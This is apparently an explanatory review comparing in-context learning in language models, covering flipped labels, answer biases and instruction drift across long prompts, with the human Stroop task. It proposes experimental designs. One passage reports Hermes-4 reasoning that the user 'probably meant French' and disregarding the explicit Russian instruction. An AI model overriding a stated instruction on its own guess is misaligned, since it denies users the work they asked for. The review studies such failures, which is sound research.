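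The gain per example was small. In the last row, the log-odds of following the intended rule rose by 0.89, or about 0.11 for each incongruent example, whereas the worked example of task inference assumed 1.95. The averages also hide large differences between rules. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the intended rule was instead whether the text came from a government document or a telephone call, eight incongruent examples raised the rate at which text-davinci-002 followed the intended rule from 39.5 to 85.4 per cent. When it was whether the second sentence contained a negation, the rate rose only from 34.7 to 35.4 per cent. A result for ink and word would therefore not show how much composition matters in general.

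The comparison with Stroop is also limited because these prompts contained no instruction, and the incongruent examples were the only evidence about which rule to use. A Stroop prompt states the rule at the start, so its examples provide less new information.

### Labels that contradict a habit

Other experiments reverse familiar labels, so that positive reviews are labeled "negative" and negative ones "positive". In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) used 32 examples per prompt and reversed a growing share of the labels. They scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that fully adopted the reversed rule would score close to zero.

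Accuracy in text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with no reversed labels to 22.5 per cent when all were reversed. The original GPT-3 models and Flan-PaLM, the instruction-trained version of Google's PaLM, fell only to about chance, while PaLM itself fell as low as 31 per cent. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the design with 16 examples in other model families and again found that reversed labels affected larger models more.

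The share of reversed labels in a prompt is the share of examples that follow the new rule, which differs from a proportion of incongruent trials. In a congruent Stroop trial, the answer that follows the instruction also matches the word. With two reversed labels, no example can satisfy both the habit and the new rule, so every example is incongruent, and an ordinary label breaks the new rule. The Stroop equivalent would be a history of incongruent trials in which some answers name the ink color and the rest name the word. These experiments therefore show how right and wrong answers in the history can affect a model, but not how congruent trials do.

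*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) mixed examples of different tasks in one prompt and found that models could carry out several of the tasks at once, dividing their output probability among the possible answers instead of following only one rule. In larger models, these probabilities more closely matched the proportions of the tasks in the prompt.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, separated the influence of the examples from that of the labels' ordinary meaning. They gave Qwen3 models twelve examples of, for instance, sentences about animals and food. In one version the labels were "animal" and "food", and in the other the two words had swapped places. Performance was the log-odds of the correct label against the other one, with the swapped label counting as correct in the swapped version. If *R* is the part that follows the examples and *P* the part that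 follows the words' meaning, then

ordinary labels = *R* + *P*, swapped labels = *R* − *P*

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary labels | Swapped labels | *R* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Larger models do better with swapped labels because *R* grows faster than *P*, even though the habit also grows stronger. The difference between the two versions, 2*P*, resembles a congruency effect and rises from 2.2 in the smallest model to 5.7 in the largest. When the scores are converted to probabilities, however, the gap shrinks from 41 to 26 percentage points. The smallest model averages about 90 per cent, or 49 per cent with swapped labels, and the largest averages about 99.9 per cent, or 74 per cent with swapped labels. Whether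 larger models show less interference therefore depends on the measurement scale, as it can in the Stroop task.

These figures can't show a proportion effect either, because the examples and the test item always changed together. Separating their effects would require testing both ordinary and swapped items after the same examples, but the swapped rule leaves no ordinary items to test.

Training to follow instructions made PaLM less likely to adopt reversed labels, but in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model it multiplied both *R* and *P* by about 2.5 and left their ratio almost unchanged. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to adopt reversed labels, although that training included none.

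### The number of examples

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning: Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, giving them up to eight examples with reversed labels. On sentences from film reviews, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 90.4 per cent without examples to 47.4 per cent with eight reversed ones. The other 52.6 per cent of its answers followed the reversed labels.

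The stronger claim, that models never override a label's meaning, is based on a measure that is zero by definition, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its reversal, which is impossible. The accuracies show a model about halfway between following the true labels and following the reversed ones. The prompt also asked for ordinary sentiment classification, so the instruction contradicted the examples.

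Eight examples may have been too few. Bigelow and colleagues gave the same model up to 128 sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" rotated. The model did adopt the rotated labels, along an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grew, but it needed substantially more examples than it had needed to adopt a persona. This test used different texts and a different number of labels from the eight-example test, so the comparison is inexact, but it is evidence against the idea that models of this size cannot learn such labels.

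Bigelow and colleagues took the test from *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), in which Agarwal and colleagues sometimes gave models hundreds of examples or more. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) cites that paper as showing that many examples can overcome a bias, while Krishna Kumar cites it as showing that smaller models struggle even with many examples. These claims can both be true if larger models need fewer examples. In Bigelow and colleagues' persona tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama began to change after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more.

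Adding examples to a prompt does not always overcome a model's tendency to use labels in their ordinary sense. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), models learned reversed labels well above chance, but their predictions levelled off and stayed much less certain than with ordinary labels, even at the largest prompt size. The models included Falcon-40B and Llama-2-70B, so newer ones might do better.

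Experiments from 2026 also show that labels in the prompt affect language models in current applications, though reversed labels do not always teach the reversed rule. In *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026), reversed labels hurt performance more than missing labels in 22 of 25 model-task combinations. *The CRISTAL Method* (2026) swapped the labels "high growth" and "time-bomb" in a task about assets, and the performance of GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to chance. This could reflect a compromise between the examples and the models' learned habits, or a failure to follow the task.

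Language models can learn reversed labels without transformer attention. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found this ability in small state-space models, which carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text instead of accessing every earlier token. Although attention-based models gained the most from extra examples, a proportion effect in a language model would therefore not by itself show which architecture the model uses.

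### A single contradictory example

When a model has no learned response to rely on, one conflicting example can greatly reduce its accuracy. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) had four models infer an unknown arithmetic operation, or the meanings of invented words, from up to eight examples. When they made one example follow a different rule, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58.

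On the arithmetic task, when the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the models usually applied that example's operation. Qwen3-4B did so 81 per cent of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 71 per cent. Accuracy still fell when the prompt also contained seven good examples, and the size of the drop varied with the bad example's position.

This is again only superficially like a list with one incongruent trial. The models perform at chance without examples, so neither operation is a habit, and the odd example breaks the rule that the others follow, whereas an incongruent Stroop trial follows the same rule as its neighbours. The odd example is closer to one wrong answer in an otherwise correct history, and the result suggests that a Stroop experimenter should record the position as well as the number of errors.

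### Frequent answers and recent answers

Models can also favour an answer because it has appeared often or recently in the prompt, regardless of the text they are classifying. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) calls these tendencies majority-label bias and recency bias. Given three film reviews labelled positive and then one labelled negative, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 classified nearly 90 per cent of new reviews as negative, so recency outweighed the majority. Reordering four examples could move accuracy from 54.3 to 93.4 per cent.

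The biases also appeared when the model completed facts. It gave the answers from the first two of four examples about 8 percentage points too often, and the answers from the third and fourth about 14 and 16 points too often.

Much of the lost accuracy came from a general shift towards one label, and the model could still tell the reviews apart. For one prompt, raising the probability required for a "positive" answer from 50 to 68 per cent gave 94 per cent accuracy. Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift by replacing a review with "N/A". In their example, the model still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8 per cent. A Stroop experimenter could likewise put an empty item after each history of trials to measure which colours the model already favours.

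Later models still show majority-label bias, to different degrees. *BiasICL* (2025) kept the number of example images constant and raised the share labelled as showing a disease. The rate at which vision-language models gave that diagnosis rose nearly linearly with this share. In a test with four film reviews, the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found less majority-label bias in larger and instruction-trained models.

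Liu found a much sharper change when all the examples had the same label. Each prompt had eight examples labelled "dog" or "cat", and the test was to recognise descriptions of dogs. Qwen3-8B was right 86 per cent of the time when the labels were balanced, 42 per cent when seven were "cat", and never when all eight were "cat". In a related test, Liu replaced the labels with five nonsense words. Four models then gave those words a combined 42 to 67 per cent of the probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2 per cent.

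Liu concludes that models treat the answers they have seen as the full set of allowed answers. This makes it harder to test for copying with a new ink colour, since a model might avoid "green" only because no earlier answer had used it. Listing all the permitted colours in the instruction would help. The problem may be smaller in chat models, since the accuracy gap between balanced and one-label prompts shrank to 18 points when Liu gave an instruction-trained Llama its usual chat format.

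Majority-label bias does not depend on trial type or conflict. If every ink colour appears equally often in both lists, no colour is in the majority, so the bias cannot produce a list-wide proportion effect.

Recency is harder to see in newer models because opposing influences can cancel. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found attention heads that favour later examples and about two dozen others that work against the most recent label. Reordering twelve examples left average performance unchanged but moved the log-odds by more than 1 on half of the prompts. Disabling the second group of heads made the model prefer whichever label came last. Order can therefore matter even when its average effect is zero. *SMMILE* (2025) reports a recency bias in vision-language models on medical questions when the last example has the same answer as the test question.

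### The last answer and the last trial's type

A bias towards the last answer depends on which colour the model named on the previous trial, whereas the congruency sequence effect depends on whether the word and ink matched on that trial. If the current trial is GREEN in blue ink, the right answer is "blue".

| Previous trial | Type | Last answer | Effect of a bias towards the last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
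| RED in red | Congruent | "red" | Favours a colour absent from the current trial |
| YELLOW in red | Incongruent | "red" | The same |
| BLUE in blue | Congruent | "blue" | Helps |
| RED in blue | Incongruent | "blue" | Helps equally |

The bias predicts no difference between RED in red and YELLOW in red as previous trials, but a sequence effect requires one.

The two can still be confounded when an experimenter removes repetitions. In a random list that uses only red and blue and is half congruent, the answer repeats on half of the trial pairs in each of the four conditions, so the bias cancels. A common precaution is to remove pairs in which exactly the same stimulus appears twice. After that, two consecutive trials that are both congruent or both incongruent never share an answer. If the bias adds *b* to the log-odds of the right answer when the answer repeats and subtracts *b* when it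 changes, the averages shift as follows.

| | CC | CI | IC | II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the answer repeats | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average change in log-odds | −*b* | 0 | 0 | −*b* |

The sequence effect, (CC − CI) − (IC − II), therefore changes by −2*b*. A bias towards the last answer would hide a real effect of that size, while a bias against it, like that of the opposing heads in Qwen3-4B, would create a false effect. The design with two alternating sets of colours, described earlier, avoids this problem.

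None of these experiments varied whether the last example was congruent while keeping its label the same. The prompts of Si and colleagues would suit such a test because eight of their examples fitted both rules and eight fitted only one. An experimenter could end the prompt with either kind of example without changing the last label or the overall mix. Adding test items on which the two rules agree would then provide all four conditions of the sequence effect.

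## Following an instruction when the inputs change within a prompt

Most of those classification prompts had no instruction, so only the examples indicated the task. A Stroop list starts with an instruction. People often use language models the same way, stating a rule once and then supplying a long series of inputs.

### A shift within one prompt

Let *f*(*x*) be the answer that the instruction requires for input *x*, and *h*(*x*) the model's habitual answer. The input is congruent if these match and incongruent if they differ. In a shift, the instruction stays fixed while the share of incongruent inputs rises or falls partway through the prompt. Changing the task is not a shift, because it changes *f*, and neither is lengthening the conversation without changing this share.

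Suppose a model is told to report the amount in the table, not the caption, on each of 40 pages of accounts. The caption matches the table on the first 30 pages but gives an outdated figure on the last ten. A model that copies the captions gets the first 30 pages right, so its answers there can't be distinguished from those of a model that follows the instruction. It gets the last ten wrong, for an overall accuracy of 75 per cent.

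An error on page 31 may not be due to the shift, since the model may have been biased toward captions from the start. An experimenter could test the same differing page at the start of the prompt, after 30 agreeing pages, and after 30 differing pages with correct answers. If the model does equally badly in the first two positions, the agreeing pages didn't hurt its performance. If it does worse after the agreeing pages, but not after irrelevant text of the same length, the agreement probably caused the drop.

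Conflict monitoring predicts that 30 easy pages will hurt performance if control starts high, while task inference predicts that agreement alone will not hurt it. Copying specific earlier answers should matter little, because the amounts change from page to page.

The opposite shift is harder to detect. Once the captions are correct again, a model that goes back to reading them makes no mistakes, so the experimenter has to keep including an occasional page with an incorrect caption.

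### Human lists that change partway

People seem to adjust more when a list changes from mostly congruent to mostly incongruent than when it changes the other way. In 2013, Abrahamse and colleagues found that the congruency effect shrank quickly after the first kind of change but grew little or not at all after the second. In *The asymmetric list shift effect*, Treittinger, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the same people go through both changes.

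In the first experiment, 50 people pressed keys to identify the ink colour of four colour words. Each session had two lists of 200 trials, one about 80 per cent congruent and the other about 20 per cent. Participants did the lists in one order on one day and in the reverse order on another, and half started with each order. The instruction stayed the same, and nobody told them that the proportion of congruent trials would change.

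The second experiment put everything in one session and added 200 trials, half of them congruent, before each change. The third added purple and pink as diagnostic colours. The fourth replaced colour words with faces. Its 48 participants had to identify each face while ignoring a name that might belong to someone else, and they learned six new faces and names before the second change. The table gives the average congruency effects in milliseconds.

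| Experiment and items | Mostly congruent to mostly incongruent | Fall | Mostly incongruent to mostly congruent | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all items | 158 to 43 | 115 | 43 to 118 | 75 |
| 2, all items | 115 to 41 | 74 | 37 to 79 | 42 |
| 3, inducers | 179 to 58 | 121 | 63 to 143 | 80 |
| 4, inducers | 170 to 50 | 120 | 42 to 110 | 68 |
| 4, diagnostic items | 153 to 65 | 88 | 79 to 100 | 21 |

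The fall was larger than the rise in every row, but the difference was statistically reliable only in the first and fourth experiments. The diagnostic colours in the third experiment showed no list effect.

The order of the changes also mattered. In the three colour-word experiments, only people who began with the mostly congruent list showed a reliable asymmetry. In the first experiment, their congruency effect fell by 164 milliseconds and later rose by 60. With faces, both groups showed the asymmetry on the inducer items, but only the group that began with the mostly congruent list showed it reliably on the diagnostic items.

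One explanation is that people who have learned to focus on the ink hardly process the word any more, so they don't notice when it becomes useful. Schmidt instead proposed that people get better at incongruent trials with practice, which adds to a fall in the congruency effect and works against a rise.

The averages cannot decide between these explanations. For the first experiment, the fall minus the rise is

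(158 − 43) − (118 − 43) = (158 + 43) − (43 + 118) = 40

The right-hand side adds the congruency effects in the two first lists and subtracts those in the two second lists. The asymmetry therefore equals the overall decline from first lists to second lists, and a practice benefit of 20 milliseconds per list would produce all of it. For the diagnostic items in the fourth experiment, the required benefit is about 34 milliseconds.

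Treittinger and colleagues favour an adjustment of control as the explanation for the fourth experiment, partly because the congruency effect did not decline reliably between the first change and the second. But the new faces may have restarted the practice, and they acknowledge that learning from one list to the next within each change remained possible. Testing a group on two lists of the same kind would measure that learning. They also cite a 2025 study in which Kelber and colleagues found the asymmetry in response times in two of three experiments, and found no sign in those two that practice had changed the congruency effect.

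They suggest that people can "reset" their attention when the context changes obviously, as it did with the new faces. No group continued with the old faces, so this remains a guess.

### The same asymmetry from task inference

A model could show this asymmetry without practice or a rigid focus. In the worked example with forgetting, suppose that a list with 25 per cent incongruent trials is followed by one with 75 per cent, or the reverse. In either direction, the remaining distance to the new average log-odds shrinks by 20 per cent on each trial. The table gives the resulting probability of the "word" rule.

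| Trials since the shift | To 75% incongruent | To 25% incongruent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 17% |
| Many | 0.3% | 26% |

Three trials after the shift, the probability has completed about nine tenths of its fall but only one tenth of its rise. On the log-odds scale, the two adjustments are equally fast. Without forgetting, the probability would fall but never rise again, because congruent trials would not undo the evidence from incongruent ones. If a model becomes careful quickly but careless slowly, experimenters should therefore check the log-odds before comparing it with people.

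### Earlier answers that break the instruction

If the model copies the caption on page 31, the wrong amount stays in the prompt. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) measured how much such earlier answers affect 13 models. In one test, the user asked for "USA" as the answer to every question, but the history contained between 1 and 50 questions that the assistant had apparently answered with "EU". Other tests required some work, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier translations were all in French.

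The table shows how often five of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all history lengths. It also gives the shortest tested history at which each model followed it half the time or less.

| Model | Fixed phrases | Half or less after | Tasks | Half or less after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 answers |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 answers | 67% | 22 answers |
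| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 answers | 62% | 16 answers |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 answer | 57% | 43 answers |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 answer | 32% | 6 answers |

With fixed phrases, the models' scores did not correlate reliably with their scores on two benchmarks of general ability, one of difficult science questions and one of instruction-following.

This is a harsher test than a shift in a Stroop list, because every earlier answer breaks the rule and the type of input never changes. It shows what could happen after a shift has caused a run of errors, but not whether congruent inputs would cause the first error.

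The content of the instruction strongly affected how often some models followed it. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to repeat "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" 87 per cent of the time, but followed instructions to repeat the opposite statements only 6 per cent of the time. A test that used only the agreeable phrases would have greatly overestimated how often the model follows instructions.

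The form of the answers also affected how often models followed the instruction. GPT-5.2 followed it on 10 per cent of trials when the answer was always "USA", on 17 per cent when it had to sort questions into categories with one word, and on 79 or 94 per cent, depending on the topic, when it had to write a few sentences on a set topic. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied answers protect a model from continuing the pattern. Llama 3.3 was a large exception, falling from 99 per cent with "USA" to 51 and 73 per cent with the sentences. If the conclusion holds for most models, Stroop lists with one-word answers may exaggerate how often models fail to follow such instructions in longer and more varied work.

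Written reasoning helped the two models tested with it. In that comparison, GPT-5.2 rose from 17 to 64 per cent with fixed phrases and from 57 to 92 per cent on tasks. Hermes-4 70B rose from 2 to 68 per cent with fixed phrases and from 4 to 60 per cent on tasks. In some of Hermes's remaining failures, the reasoning appears to show task inference. In one, the model concluded that the user had probably meant French all along, because the earlier answers were in French. In another failure, the model settled on "USA" in its reasoning but then answered "EU". Inference about the user's wishes cannot explain that error.

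Much weaker evidence than a long run of answers can also affect how models follow an instruction. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) placed a single sentence of competing usage after an instruction, and the models' behaviour depended on how the sentence related to the rule. When two explicit instructions conflict, their position strongly influences which one a model follows. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting with instructions embedded in realistic text. In 25 of them, the model followed the later instruction more than half the time.

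### Changes of task and longer conversations

Other experiments change the task, the length of the conversation or the information available. These are confounds that a test of shifts in the inputs has to rule out.

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, gave models six turns of one task with correct answers, then a question from a different task. (This is not the group behind the coin-flip experiments.) The table shows the relative change in accuracy on multiple-choice algebra questions, compared with asking the same questions without any history.

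| History | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | −10% | −8% | −19% | −23% |
| Classifying film reviews | +2% | −9% | −13% | +12% |
| The same kind of algebra | +16% | 0% | −1% | +33% |

Several of these figures are very uncertain. For example, GPT-3.5's loss after the summaries was 10 per cent with a margin of 11. When the final question was about a film review, a switch never changed accuracy by more than about 5 per cent. Changing the task can therefore hurt performance, but the effect depends on the pair of tasks, and the models tested are old.

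*Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) compares a switched history with one from the same task, because an empty history would differ in length as well as content. For a shift in the mix of inputs, the matching baseline would be a history of the same length with a constant mix.

Gupta and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They take the model's most probable response without the history, then compute how much the history lowers that response's log probability. This could be useful for monitoring a stream of inputs, but it also picks up harmless changes. Llama 2's largest value in the algebra test, 31.5, came from a history of the same kind of algebra, which barely changed its average accuracy. The model may just have worded its answers differently.

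An instruction can also lose influence when the task stays the same. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different instructions, such as always replying in French or always being joyful. At each of eight rounds, they asked one copy a test question and scored how well its reply followed its instruction. In 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to adopt the other copy's. It also drifted from its own instruction when the other copy had no special instruction.

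Li and colleagues suspect that the drift occurs because the model's attention weights on its instruction shrink as the conversation goes on. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the instruction dropped each time the other speaker took a turn and stayed roughly level while the model wrote. This pattern is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it, and total attention did not predict the quality of estimates in the coin-flip experiments.

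A claim that compliance collapses between turns 5 and 20 has weaker support. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) attributes it to an illustrative example in informal blog posts.

The largest losses over several turns appear when the user reveals the instruction bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split the details of programming, mathematics and writing tasks across a conversation, and the scores of 15 models fell by an average of 39 per cent. When a single message listed the same details, the models kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording does not explain the drop. The models often guessed at missing details and then relied too heavily on their early attempts.

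Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than a lack of ability. Missing information is central to either explanation, but a Stroop prompt has none missing. The closest comparison is a translation task in which Laban and Hayashi revealed two more sentences per turn. Each sentence could mostly stand alone, and neither GPT-4o nor its smaller version got worse. Spreading independent items over several turns therefore doesn't in itself hurt performance, at least for those two models and when the items contain no competing answer.

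### What a test of shifts could show

The figures below are invented accuracies for three models on the accounts, with every earlier answer corrected.

| Model | Agreeing pages | Differing pages after mostly agreeing ones | Differing pages after mostly differing ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 70% | 95% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Model A shows a proportion effect, so its compliance depends on the pages it has already processed. Someone who tested it on a batch of difficult pages would overestimate how well it handles a rare difficult page in a routine batch. The proportion effect alone would not be evidence of conflict adaptation. If the model also had a sequence effect, its errors would cluster on differing pages that immediately follow agreeing ones.

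Neither model B nor model C shows a proportion effect, although B always follows the instruction and C never does. A difference of zero is therefore reassuring only if accuracy on the differing pages is also high. Even then, B's probabilities might vary with the mix in a way that would cause errors on a harder version of the task.

All three models are perfect on the agreeing pages. Ordinary accuracy tests risk the same mistake when most of their items agree with what the model would do anyway. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that advanced models score close to the maximum on instruction-following benchmarks. Camassa and Shiller point out that existing benchmarks do not put contrary evidence about the model's behaviour into the prompt, so high scores on them are little evidence about a shift.

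### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

An obvious precaution is to start the prompt with a few solved pages with differing figures. None of these experiments tested this with a standing instruction and a later shift in the inputs. Si and colleagues found that incongruent examples helped in prompts without an instruction. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) combined instructions with three examples each, but the share of acceptable answers rose in only 12 of 20 models. Those examples were ordinary demonstrations, not chosen to conflict with a habit.

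The effect of early examples may also fade. In the worked example with forgetting, only about a thousandth of an incongruent trial's effect on the log-odds remains 30 trials later. If real models forget at a similar rate, spreading the examples through the prompt would be better than putting them all at the start. A test could compare the two placements.

More evidence supports repeating the instruction. Li and colleagues inserted it again before the user's messages, which reduced drift, especially late in the conversation. They also raised the share of attention on the instruction from π to π*ᵏ*, with *k* below 1, so that a share of 10 per cent becomes 32 per cent if *k* is 0.5. This worked better early in the conversation. Both methods somewhat reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions when applied strongly. Laban and Hayashi had the user restate all the details at the end of the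 conversation, which recovered about half of the lost performance in GPT-4o. Restating them at every turn recovered less than a fifth.

Camassa and Shiller also tried telling models that someone else had written the earlier answers. Five of six models then followed the instruction more often, with Gemma 3 12B rising from 14 to 54 per cent. The sixth, Llama 3.3, dropped from 100 to 52 per cent. The samples were small, so the average benefit is uncertain. Asking a model what it will do is a poor safeguard. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14 per cent of the time but did so 93 per cent of the time. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a prediction lowered its compliance from 41 to 14 per cent.

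Reasoning helped against contradictory answers, but the two reasoning models that Laban and Hayashi tested lost about as much performance as the others when details arrived gradually. Training can reduce this loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to reach 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance, though they report that even frontier models still have the problem. They did not test a shift in the mix of inputs.

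If the pages do not depend on one another, the user can avoid the problem by starting a new prompt for each page. Laban and Hayashi similarly advise users to restart a conversation that has gone wrong. A new prompt will not help if the model copies the caption even when the prompt contains only one page, and it removes any earlier correct answers that might have shown the model which figure to report.
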